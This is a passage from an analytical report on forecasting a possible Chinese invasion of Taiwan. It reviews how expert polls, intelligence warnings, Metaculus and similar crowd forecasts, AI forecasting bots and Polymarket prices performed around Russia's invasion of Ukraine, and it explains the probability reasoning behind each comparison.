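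A scholar who analysed the answers for Good Authority, a political science site, found that specialists in security or in Russia did slightly better than the rest. Scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst, as did those of the Liberal school, which puts more faith in international law and institutions. But the scholar warned that a group of conspiracy theorists, who expect an intervention in every crisis, would have looked like excellent forecasters.

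TRIP polled scholars again from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*). One group answered a question about Russia and Ukraine, and the other answered one about China and Taiwan.

| Will it use military force in the next year? | Russia against Ukraine | China against Taiwan |
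|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| No | 20.1% | 68.6% |
| Don't know | 24.1% | 20.8% |

Both majorities turned out to be right, but the Russian question was easier than it looks. It covered any new use of force against Ukrainian troops, or against parts of Ukraine where Russia was not already operating. Heavy shelling in the Donbas could have counted, so many people who did not expect a full invasion should still have said yes.

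The 56% is a share of respondents, so, as with the supply-chain executives, it is consistent with very different average probabilities. TRIP also asked the scholars to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and the answers average about 6.3 for the Russian question and 6.9 for the Chinese one. These ratings don't help much in estimating the probabilities, because someone who said yes with a confidence of 6 could have meant a 60% chance of war or a 90% chance.

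Scholars probably did so much better than in 2014 partly because Western intelligence agencies had been publishing their warnings since late 2021. If the poll partly measured how many scholars believed those warnings, a planner who treats the poll and the intelligence as separate evidence will count some of the same information twice.

### Why analysts thought an invasion too costly

Experts who published forecasts were more sceptical than the poll suggests. Driedger and Polianskii reviewed prominent, mostly English-language forecasts from late 2021 until the invasion, and found that most called an all-out attack improbable. Analysts usually reasoned that an attack would lead to sanctions and a long occupation, and would endanger Putin's own hold on power. One wrote that it would make his goals practically unattainable.

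The experts who predicted that Russia would not invade Ukraine were right that the war would be ruinous, and Moscow had plenty of information that suggested as much. According to Driedger and Polianskii, they missed that the Russian leadership had become more willing to take risks and was overconfident about the outcome. For example, it did not move significant assets out of Western institutions before the invasion, and Western governments froze Russian reserves almost at once. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. The Kremlin had some grounds for its optimism, because the sanctions after 2014 had largely spared oil and gas.

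Driedger and Polianskii had themselves thought a full invasion unlikely. They defend reasoning about costs and blame the mistaken forecasts on how analysts applied it. In their review, the better forecasts combined several causes and stated their assumptions. One economist who argued that Russia would probably not invade added that the Kremlin might expect benefits that outsiders didn't know about. These are good practices for experts, but the evidence for them is modest, since the reviewers already knew the outcome when they judged the forecasts and did not draw a systematic sample.

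The cost argument is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because experts can make it in almost any crisis that could lead to a large war, including those that do. Suppose they make it prominently before 80% of invasions and during 95% of the crises that end without one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, which lowers a 20% estimate of the chance of invasion to about 17%. High costs help explain why invasions are rare, but a planner who starts from the base rate has already accounted for that.

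Michaels disputes the idea that experts in general failed. Michaels reviewed what selected researchers at German universities and think tanks wrote between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, and found a steady flow of timely, accurate and convincing warnings. German foreign policy officials were surprised anyway, and some said in interviews that they had expected the high costs to stop Moscow. A planner at the time would have had to choose between these warnings and the majority view. The study can't show how often the same researchers warn of wars that don't happen, because it covers only the four months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

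### Why intelligence was right about onset and wrong about course

American intelligence agencies had direct evidence about Russian intentions, which most scholars lacked. Germany's foreign intelligence service had less. Its chief later said that about two weeks before the invasion, the service was confident that a large-scale attack was coming. On 16 February 2022 the service told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but had not yet given the order. The chief arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening of 23 February and had to flee when Russia invaded the next day.

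Some German officials discounted the American and British warnings because they didn't know the sources. A specific public warning from an agency still deserves much more weight than a general argument about costs. If agencies issue such warnings before 60% of invasions and in 10% of similar crises that end peacefully, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a warning raises a 20% estimate of invasion to 60%. Outsiders can only guess at these percentages, since agencies keep much of their record secret.

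The same agencies wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days because it is harder to find out how well an army will fight than whether its government has decided to attack. Spies can discover the decision, but the government itself may not know how good its army is. Putin expected weak Ukrainian resistance, so an agent who accurately reported the Kremlin's expectations would have repeated its mistake.

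Experts outside government made the same error. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong*, note that many of the prominent analysts were political scientists who follow Russian military affairs, and they urge governments to listen to many types of expert. A specialist in Russian weapons and doctrine may know little about Ukraine's army, and the course of a war depends on both armies. Western governments hesitated to send advanced weapons partly because they expected Russia to overrun Ukraine before Ukraine could use them.

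*Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022), by an analyst of the Russian military, defends the analysts. It warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian power and attributes much of Russia's failure to Moscow's inaccurate political assumptions. This may be a fair defence of their account of Russia's equipment and units, but predicting how a war will go also requires predicting how well its leaders will plan it.

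For Taiwan, this suggests trusting intelligence agencies more about whether China has decided to attack than about whether a landing would succeed. Xi may misjudge China's untested forces as badly as Putin misjudged Russia's.

### How "ready by 2027" became a forecast

The talk of 2027 comes from Davidson's 2021 testimony, in which he called the threat to Taiwan "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". In the words that Altman (2026) reprints in *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong*, he mentions neither an order from Xi nor a date for an invasion. But journalists and officials began to call the years up to 2027 the "Davidson window".

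Officials soon tried to correct the impression this gave. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress later in 2021 that China planned to be capable of invading by 2027 (Domino Theory, *Is China Invading Taiwan in 2027?*). In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the military to be ready by 2027. Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024) quotes him as adding that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade "in 2027 or any other year".

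Later accounts kept dropping the qualification. In March 2025 an editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) merged Davidson's 2021 testimony with Burns's 2023 remarks, saying that Davidson had warned in 2021 of Xi's order to be ready. That month Taiwan itself named 2027 for the first time as a year in which China might invade, according to The Washington Times (2025). The headline of Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) called the year China's "target date for potential takeover", although the article quoted Burns on readiness.

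A planner who reads ten such articles mostly reads the same few statements repeated. General Clark said in October 2026 that the window was still relevant, but he was not an independent source. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* notes that he had been Davidson's chief of staff and helped to prepare the testimony.

### What American officials think now

In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the American intelligence agencies wrote that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. They added that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, observes that the assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's remarks. Burns had spoken only of readiness, so the assessment is consistent with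 what he said.

By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and left only two active officials, including Xi, on a military commission that once had seven. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party won again, the officials thought, China might increasingly consider using force.

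Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, sounded more worried in December. Altman (2026), in *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, reports that Paparo refused to treat 2027 as a "go by date" but said that China's confidence was increasing. Paparo said China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. These views are compatible, since a military can grow quickly while its leaders remain dissatisfied with it.

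The warnings about Ukraine began only a few months before the invasion, so even if an invasion were coming in 2027, Xi might well not have made a plan for it by March 2026. Suppose agencies would report "no plan" 40% of the time if an invasion were coming in 2027, and 95% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.42, and the March assessment lowers a 2% chance for that year to about 0.9%.

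The effect on a longer plan is much smaller. With a 2% annual hazard from 2027 to 2031, the five-year chance of an invasion is 9.6%. If the planner lowers the 2027 hazard to 0.9% and raises the 2028 hazard to 3% after the officials' remarks about the election, the five-year chance is still about 9.5%. The owner of a factory that will open in 2030 needs this five-year figure, though it matters little to a company deciding how many chips to buy next spring.

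Outside government, some experts think the danger of a war over Taiwan is exaggerated. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, says that talk about 2027 causes unnecessary panic. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that an invasion would risk nuclear escalation and be politically dangerous for the Chinese Communist Party. The same kind of argument, that an invasion would do the attacker too much harm, failed in Ukraine, where foreign analysts saw the likely harm before 2022 but Putin apparently did not. It has more support here because American intelligence reports that Chinese officials do see the dangers. It is less clear whether they tell Xi. Defectors from the Russian state described officials who affirmed what they thought Putin wanted to hear, and Xi, who has purged most of his top commanders, may face the same problem.

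Specialists surveyed by Defense Priorities, another Washington think tank, also disagreed substantially about how the United States would respond to a conflict over Taiwan and how it should (Kavanagh 2025, *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*). Experts therefore dispute how likely Taiwan is to have to fight alone, and the lessons of the CSIS invasion game depend heavily on that likelihood.

### Warnings that may prevent the war

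Some people who warn of war hope their warnings will help prevent it. Davidson said in November 2026 that if no war came, this would mean that the measures he had recommended, such as more missiles and a different distribution of American forces in the region, "have been effective". The United States published its intelligence about Ukraine partly to deter Russia, according to Cohen and O'Brien. If Putin had called off the invasion, many people would have remembered the warnings as a false alarm.

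The argument is reasonable, but people could use it to excuse any warning that fails to come true. Suppose that if Davidson was right about the danger, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 30% without new measures and 15% with them, and that if he exaggerated, it was 3% either way. The chance of peace would then be 85% if he was right and the measures worked, and 97% if he exaggerated. Peace would therefore count slightly against his warning, with a likelihood ratio of 0.88. Even if he was right about the danger, peace would be only weak evidence that the measures worked, because it would be about 1.2 times as likely if they worked (85%) as if they did nothing (70%).

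The reasons China held back would be better evidence. Those that American officials gave in October were mostly internal to China and Taiwan, which counts somewhat against Davidson's view. But Chinese officials' fear of failure may be partly due to the missiles and bases that he wanted.

People who warn of war may have other motives too. The Stimson Center claims that many politicians and defence leaders treat an invasion as inevitable because they need a threat to justify their budgets. Davidson now sits on the board of a defence contractor. Warnings from people with such interests can still be true, but these people are more likely to give warnings when there is little danger, which lowers the likelihood ratio of their warnings. Analysts can also have a reason to play down the danger, for instance if they work for companies that depend on trade with China.

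Tetlock and colleagues propose a way for rival camps to settle such disputes. Each side would state its probabilities in advance, say how far it would change its mind after particular events, and then accept how its forecasts scored. For Taiwan, those who share Davidson's fears and those who doubt them could each estimate the chance of a blockade or invasion within two years of the 2028 election, with separate estimates for each possible winner, with and without the American deployments. They could also agree on what each side would expect to see before then, such as the scale of Chinese landing exercises. The side that was wrong about the exercises would have to revise its estimate then, without waiting to see whether a war broke out.

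## Crowd forecasts and selected forecasters

Forecasting platforms already work much as Tetlock and colleagues want rival experts to work. People give probabilities before anyone knows the answer, and the platform scores them afterwards.

On 30 December 2021, a user called Nick-Nolan (2021) asked forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public site run by a company that Tetlock co-founded, whether by 31 May 2022 NATO or one of its members would accuse Russian forces of invading Ukraine. "Invading" meant sending in ground troops without Kyiv's consent, and accusations about Crimea didn't count. Forecasters could choose "no" or one of three kinds of "yes", for an attack on the Donbas alone, on other territory alone, or on both. Asking about an accusation let the site settle the question from public statements. The 377 forecasters could revise their answers at any time, and they made 2,161 forecasts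 in all. Sites like this usually score a forecast for as long as it stands, so being right from December counts for more than being right only on the eve of the war.

Platforms also use the scores to select people. In March 2022 Metaculus, another public forecasting site, recruited 13 "Pro Forecasters" for a project on nuclear risk. According to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, most of them had scores in the top 2%, had forecast on at least 75 resolved questions, had a year or more of experience and regularly explained their forecasts.

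Among thousands of forecasters, some will score well by luck, so a second good result from the same people is better evidence of skill than the first. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, won the 2020 season of an American forecasting tournament. It won again in 2021 with a relative score of −3.26 (lower is better), against −0.89 for the runner-up. If 20 equally skilled teams had entered, the previous winner would have had a 1 in 20 chance of winning again.

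### Combining the forecasts

Taking the median is a simple way to combine forecasts, but it can waste evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 50% probability of war. One reads about troop movements and the other about a failed negotiation, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of war. Both forecasters move to 75%, so the median is 75%. Someone who had read both reports would multiply the ratios, reach odds of 9 to 1 and forecast 90%. But if both forecasters had read the same report, 75% would be right.

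"Extremizing" is a compromise between these cases. The usual formula raises the group's average odds to a power a, greater than 1:

extremized odds = (average odds)^a

The average here is normally a geometric mean, found by multiplying n forecasters' odds together and taking the nth root. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) describes how Sam Marks and Eric Neyman combined several hundred readers' predictions this way. They used a = 1.55, which had worked best on Metaculus data. For the two forecasters above, this gives odds of 3^1.55, or about 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. Neyman suggested a smaller power when forecasters agree closely, since they are probably using the same information.

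The formula can mislead when applied to rare wars. Neyman describes extremizing as a push away from the information that all the forecasters share, which need not be 50%. Suppose a crowd gives a 10% chance of an invasion. Pushing that forecast away from 50% lowers it to about 3%, but pushing it away from a base rate of 2% raises it to about 22%, because the crowd evidently has alarming information and may be underreacting to it. A planner using a platform's forecast needs to know which starting point the platform uses.

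### The intelligence tournament

IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, tested such methods in a tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, named the best 2% "superforecasters" and had them work in teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and that IARPA then dropped the other university teams.

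A famous claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) quotes a correction by the research firm Arb. The Good Judgment Project's best aggregation method did outperform the intelligence community. But a prediction market among the project's forecasters did about as well as a similar market among analysts, and the forecasters' plain average did notably worse than the analysts. Part of the margin therefore came from the aggregation method, which the agencies could have applied to their own analysts' forecasts. Arb also reviewed thirteen other comparisons of forecasters and experts and found no clear winner. In one, the experts lost because they didn't update often enough.

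### Forecasting the invasion of Ukraine

Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community's forecast on five dates before the invasion. Richard Hanania, a writer who was publicly forecasting the same question, recorded the community's forecast on other dates.

| Date | Community forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.42 |
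| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 2 February | 49% | 0.26 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 16 February | 60% | 0.16 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

If each reading stood until the next, the crowd's average score from 12 December to the invasion on 24 February was about 0.31. Answering 50% throughout would have scored better, at 0.25, but 50% would have been a strange answer in early December. Sticking to a 2% base rate would have scored 0.96. The crowd also did better than most published analysts, who were still calling an all-out attack improbable. But a company that needed two months to move its staff out of Kyiv would have had to act on a forecast of about 35%.

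Metaculus also published a forecast that gave more weight to forecasters with better records. Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus reported on about 18 February, when more than 900 people had made over 4,500 forecasts, that the community median was 79% and the weighted forecast was 65%. The weighted forecast did worse, with a Brier score of 0.12 compared with 0.04 for the median. This is little reason to distrust the weighting, because the invasion was only 0.79/0.65, or about 1.2, times as probable under the median as under the weighted forecast, and Metaculus based the weights on many questions.

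Dempsey also listed the evidence the forecasters were watching. The signs of an invasion included reports that more than 60% of Russia's ground combat power was near the border, a new bridge over the Pripyat river in Belarus, and President Biden's statement that he was convinced Putin had decided to attack, while Russia's claim to be withdrawing troops and China's decision not to evacuate its embassy suggested otherwise. Much of the alarming evidence came from the American government, and the crowd mainly contributed a judgement about how far to believe it. Its 75% forecast, like the scholars' poll, was therefore only partly independent of the intelligence warnings. Hanania, whose forecasts were 10 to 20 points above Metaculus throughout February, attributes the difference to his judgement that American intelligence was probably right.

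Other platforms are harder to compare because their questions had different deadlines. In a post published days after the invasion, Astral Codex Ten discussed a comparison by the forecaster Clay Graubard. Good Judgment's superforecasters reacted most sharply to news, while the forecast at INFER, a platform for policy questions, rose slowly in an almost straight line. Metaculus looked best, though the question wording may partly explain this. Manifold, where people trade with play money, was at only 36% on 14 February. Good Judgment Open's final crowd forecast gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, but this is not evidence of foresight because forecasters could still update after the attack began.

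The same crowd had done badly on another war six months earlier. According to Hanania, Metaculus gave the Taliban a 60% chance of taking Kabul by 2026 until a week before the city fell in August 2021. Assuming a constant risk, that is a little under 20% a year. The forecasters thought the Taliban would probably take Kabul but underestimated how quickly the government could collapse.

### Forecasting the fall of Kyiv

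Once the invasion began, the crowd made nearly the same mistake as the experts. On the first day, Metaculus forecasters gave Kyiv up to a 90% chance of falling by 1 April. The question defined this as Russian control of six of the city's ten districts. Their forecast fell to 69% on 28 February (a Brier score of 0.48), 14% on 14 March (0.02) and 2% on 21 March (0.0004).

The estimate fell almost every day, which is suspicious. If people can predict that a forecast will be lower tomorrow, they should lower it today. Astral Codex Ten considered several explanations, including old predictions that slowed changes in Metaculus' average and a general reluctance to update. A reader of the blog pointed out that a forecast with a deadline should fall anyway if nothing happens, because less time remains. A 69% chance over 32 days implies a daily risk of about 3.6%. If that risk had stayed the same,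 the forecast would have fallen to 48% by 14 March and 33% by 21 March. The rest of the fall came from people learning that Russia was doing badly.

The forecasters updated much more slowly on whether Russia would take at least three of six large cities by 1 June. The forecast was 71% on 28 February, 70% on 14 March and still 53% on 21 March, when almost nobody expected Kyiv to fall. The six cities were Kyiv, Kharkiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol and Kherson, and Russia took only the last two. The Kyiv question had attracted more predictions than any other on the war, so a planner should expect forecasts to adjust more slowly on questions that attract fewer predictions.

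The Kyiv record suggests treating a crowd's first forecasts about the course of a war over Taiwan with great caution, but checking them again after a week or two. The later forecasts could come in time for a company deciding whether to reroute chip shipments, but too late for one that had to set its stockpile before the war.

### Nuclear war and other very rare events

Soon after the invasion, eight forecasters assembled by Samotsvety put the chance of dying from a nuclear explosion in London during the next month at 24 in a million, or about ten hours of lost life expectancy for somebody with 50 years left. They did not recommend leaving major cities. Their individual estimates varied widely, from less than a minute of lost life expectancy to about two days, a factor of more than 2,800.

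Metaculus' 13 professional forecasters gave a median probability of 0.35% to a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia before 2023, defined as at least 100 warheads launched by each side. On the project's other questions they could enter only whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so an answer of 1% could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. A 1% forecast on a platform with such a floor is best read as an upper limit.

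One of the professionals broke the path to nuclear war into four steps: a clash that killed more than 100 NATO troops, NATO's collective defence, a Russian nuclear strike on a member, and then full-scale war. Breaking a rare event into steps gives forecasters something to reason about, but errors can multiply. If a forecaster's probability is half the correct value at each of the four steps, the final estimate is one sixteenth of the correct value.

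Such estimates are hard to correct from outcomes. If one forecaster gives 0.35% a year and another 3.5%, it would take about 70 years of peace for the evidence to favour the first by ten to one. On easier questions, the professionals gave an 11% chance that Russia would detonate any nuclear weapon before 2023, tests included, and a 35% chance that it would place some in Belarus by then. Neither happened before 2023, which fits their forecasts but does not show that 0.35% was right.

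Experts tend to be more worried about catastrophe than superforecasters are. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped to run, experts put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. There is better evidence that the superforecasters are well calibrated, but it comes from questions that closed within about two years. Experts know more about how a catastrophe might happen, but people who fear one are more likely to become experts. Since nobody can soon establish which estimate is better, a planner can check whether the decision would be the same at both figures, and look for better evidence only if it would not.

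### What the crowd expects over Taiwan

*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is Metaculus' main question on the subject. A user opened it in May 2022, and it had drawn 886 forecasters by November 2025. The "2025" part resolved as "no" on 1 January 2025, so "2028" means before 1 January 2028. *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023) works the same way but had only 90 forecasters.

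| Event | Deadline (1 January) | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | 2028 | 20% (July 2025) | 10% (November 2025) |
| Full-scale invasion | 2030 | 25% (December 2024) | 30% (July 2025) |
| Full-scale invasion | 2035 | 35% (December 2024) | 41% (July 2025) |
| Full-scale blockade | 2030 | 40% (January 2025) | 40% (November 2025) |
| Full-scale blockade | 2035 | 60% (January 2025) | 70% (November 2025) |
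| China controls at least half of Taiwan | 2030 | – | 13% (November 2025) |

In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters also gave a 5% chance of an invasion before 2026. Combined with their forecasts for later deadlines, this implies an annual hazard of about 8% in 2026 and 2027, 6% in 2028 and 2029, and 3% from 2030 to 2034. By November the hazard for 2026 and 2027 had dropped to about 5% a year. The forecast for an invasion before 2028 had fallen from 20% to 10%, while four peaceful months would explain a fall only to about 17%. Metaculus forecasters had raised their 2030 and 2035 estimates between December 2024 and July 2025. These estimates can change considerably within a year, so a planner should not base a budget on a single day's forecast.

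The American officials who called an invasion before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times, could have meant the crowd's 10% or 1%.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports a much lower risk, with a consensus forecast of 1% that China's military would "invade, blockade, or attack the main island of Taiwan" between 25 November 2025 and 25 May 2026. If that risk stayed constant, it would add up to about 8% by 2030. Metaculus' 40% for a blockade alone implies about 6% for every six months. Unless the risk rises steeply later, for instance after Taiwan's 2028 election, at least one of the crowds is wrong.

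The RAND figure deserves more trust for the near term. Its forecasters learned the outcome within six months, while a Metaculus user who gives 70% for 2035 may wait a decade to be scored and has little reason to keep the forecast up to date. Metaculus' forecast of a blockade before 2030 was 40% in both January and November 2025, though ten quiet months should have lowered it slightly. The quiet half-year that followed had a probability of about 0.99 under RAND's rate and 0.94 under Metaculus', a ratio of about 1.05, so it is only weak evidence that RAND's rate is more accurate.

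If Metaculus' forecasts of 30% for an invasion by 2030 and 13% for Chinese control of half the island were both right, an invasion would have about a 43% chance of succeeding. In the CSIS invasion wargame, China won two of 24 iterations. The comparison is loose, since the forecasts come from different months and China might gain control through a blockade. Still, the forecasters probably either doubt the game's assumptions about American help or haven't checked their two answers against each other.

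Conditional forecasts would help planners more, but few people make them. In June 2026, only 19 forecasters had contributed to Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, which put the chance of invasion at 10% if China renounced force and 41% if it did not. Even with more forecasters, the gap would not show that renouncing force makes Taiwan safer, because a government willing to do so would already be less likely to attack. Forecasts for 2029 conditional on whether President Lai Ching-te wins or loses re-election would be more useful, since officials expect that election to affect Beijing's choice.

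Experts' public predictions about Taiwan have been much more pessimistic than the crowd's. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects several. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 and again in 2023 of an invasion within two years. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro predicted in 2022 a "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years. Her prediction doesn't contradict Metaculus, because it would come true even if China seized only an outlying island.

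### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best people on many questions. Wilson (2026) compared ten Metaculus professionals with the ten best bots in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A one-point lead means roughly that one side gave 1% more probability, in relative terms, to what actually happened. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still outscored every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close.

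The evidence covers few wars. Typical questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. For someone who already has the crowd's forecast, a bot's accuracy matters less than whether it adds information. A bot asked about Taiwan may add little, because it will probably find the Metaculus forecast in one of its first searches.

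ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives some idea of how much bots add to crowd forecasts. Half its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and entrants see the current crowd forecast or price for these. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, but noted that the human forecasts dated from 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) then compared 527 entries with the price each had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68 on its index when they saw the price, and would have scored 71 by copying it. Without the price they scored 51.5, only slightly above the 50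 earned by always answering 50%.

Models sometimes copy market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the benchmark's managers, who found that the older model GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Dominus found that the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% was "about right". On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a better Brier score than the market (0.083 against 0.100), which suggests that they added something to the prices they saw.

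Studies disagree about whether bots add information to market prices. Vaticinus Research (2026) found in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that leading models' contribution stayed near zero from 2024 to 2026. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did slightly worse than liquid markets on its own, but averaging its forecasts with market prices gave better results than the markets alone. Both findings can be right, since the first study tested general models and the second tested a system built for forecasting.

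A planner can allow for this by giving weight only to a bot's disagreement with the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives a 10% chance of a blockade, a bot gives 20%, and past questions show that the estimate should move about a fifth of the way from the crowd's forecast to the bot's, measured in log-odds. The odds then rise by a factor of 2.25^0.2, or 1.18, which raises the estimate to 11.6%. Asking more bots wouldn't raise it much further if they all read the same news. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the best ten, trailing by 12 points.

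Bots could be more useful where no crowd exists. Hardly anybody forecasts most border clashes, blockades of small ports or coast guard confrontations, and bots could answer hundreds of questions about them every month. Within a few years, that would produce a scored record on the outbreak of small conflicts, which nobody has now. It would be large enough to show whether conflicts that a forecaster gives a 5% chance break out about 5% of the time.

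## Prediction markets on invasions and strikes

Traders on a prediction market risk their own money, unlike forecasters on Metaculus. The prospect of profit attracts people who think a price is wrong, and sometimes people with secret information. Newspapers and officials have begun to treat the prices as warnings. Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that publications including *The Wall Street Journal* would show odds from Polymarket, a market that records every trade on a public blockchain (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). An article in a US Army intelligence bulletin had already proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats.

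### From a price to a probability

Each Polymarket question has a Yes share and a No share. Anyone can exchange one dollar, in a dollar-pegged digital token, for one of each. The winning share pays a dollar at the end, so the two prices add up to about a dollar. A trader who thinks an invasion has a 10% chance and sees Yes at 7 cents expects to make 3 cents on every share. If enough such traders buy, the price rises to 10 cents, which is why people read that price as a 10% chance.

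People who trade more have more influence on a market's price, so the price is not the traders' average opinion. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studies the 2024 American election on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, but people with more than 100 trades made 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. Kalshi and three other markets without a low betting limit had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 on the national race, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three models based on polls.

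An unrepresentative crowd is therefore only a weak objection to a market price. The scores are weaker evidence that markets forecast well, because they come from one national result. The markets rated Trump's chances 5 to 10 points higher than the leading models did, and he won, so any source that leaned towards him would have scored better, whatever its reason.

### Interest and thin trading in the Taiwan prices

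On 27 April 2026 a Polymarket contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of that year stood at 7.3 cents, according to Struct's *Earn 4% Markets*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket. The contract for the end of 2027 traded at about 17 cents that month. Taken at face value, the two prices imply an annual hazard for 2027 of

(0.17 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 10.5%

The money in a contract is tied up until the end, though, and this distorts long-range prices. Suppose everybody knows that an invasion is impossible, so a No share is certain to pay a dollar in 20 months. At 4% interest, 93.7 cents in a savings account would also grow to a dollar in that time, so nobody gains by paying more than that for the share. The Yes price can stay at about 6 cents, because traders who pushed it lower by buying No shares would earn less than they would from the bank.

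By the same reasoning, traders have no reason to move the 17-cent price if they all put the chance of invasion between 11.4% and 18.1%. Buying No at 83 cents beats the bank only for someone who puts the chance of peace above 0.83/0.937, or 88.6%, which means a chance of invasion below 11.4%. Buying Yes at 17 cents beats it only for someone who puts the chance of invasion above 0.17/0.937, or 18.1%. The price could therefore stay at 17 cents even if every trader put the chance at 12%.

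Polymarket removes this distortion on some contracts by paying interest. In March 2026 it was paying a "holding reward" of 4% a year on 13 long-running events, and could change the rate at will. None of the 13 was about Taiwan, but by 27 April the Taiwan contract for the end of 2026 was labelled "Earn 4%". Its price therefore needs little correction for interest as long as the reward lasts. It is unclear whether the 2027 contract also earned the reward. If it did not, its price of 17 cents was consistent with a chance as low as 11.4%.

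By 29 July the 2027 contract had fallen to 13 cents, according to *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* on Orrery, another tracking site. More than half of the drop can be explained by three months passing without an invasion, since at a constant risk the price would have gone from 17 cents to about 14.6. If the risk also stayed constant after July, the 13-cent contract would be worth about 10 cents in early December. The contract for the end of 2026, with under four weeks left, would be worth less than one cent.

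The rest of the drop may not mean much, because few people trade the contract. Traders exchanged $16,400 on it in the day before that July reading, and open orders totaled $224,500. Orrery advised putting little confidence in the day's price move. Volume can also overstate how many people have an opinion. On the Polymarket contracts they studied, Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the traded shares as wash trades, in which connected accounts trade back and forth without changing what they hold.

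Evidence on how much thin trading matters is mixed. In 24 House races whose contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi did worse than a polling model (Brier scores of 0.241 and 0.192). But Fan and colleagues found no sign that busier contracts gave earlier warnings of conflicts. A planner should discount small daily moves in the Taiwan price but need not ignore its general level.

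### Hedging

Some buyers want insurance. A company with factories in Taiwan might buy Yes at 17 cents while believing that the chance of invasion is 12%, because the payment would arrive when it needed money most. If a dollar is worth m times as much to the typical trader in war as in peace, then

price odds = true odds × m

If traders value a dollar 1.5 times as much when the event occurs as when it doesn't, a price of 17 cents corresponds to a true probability of 12%. Traders could also value the payment less than usual, for instance if they feared that a war between China and the United States would make it hard to collect.

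Hedging probably has little effect on the prices of the Taiwan contracts at present, because a firm with billions of dollars at stake could not buy useful cover in a market with $224,500 of open orders. If these markets grew, hedging would matter more, and a planner would have to ask who was buying before taking a price increase as evidence of greater danger.

### What counts as an invasion

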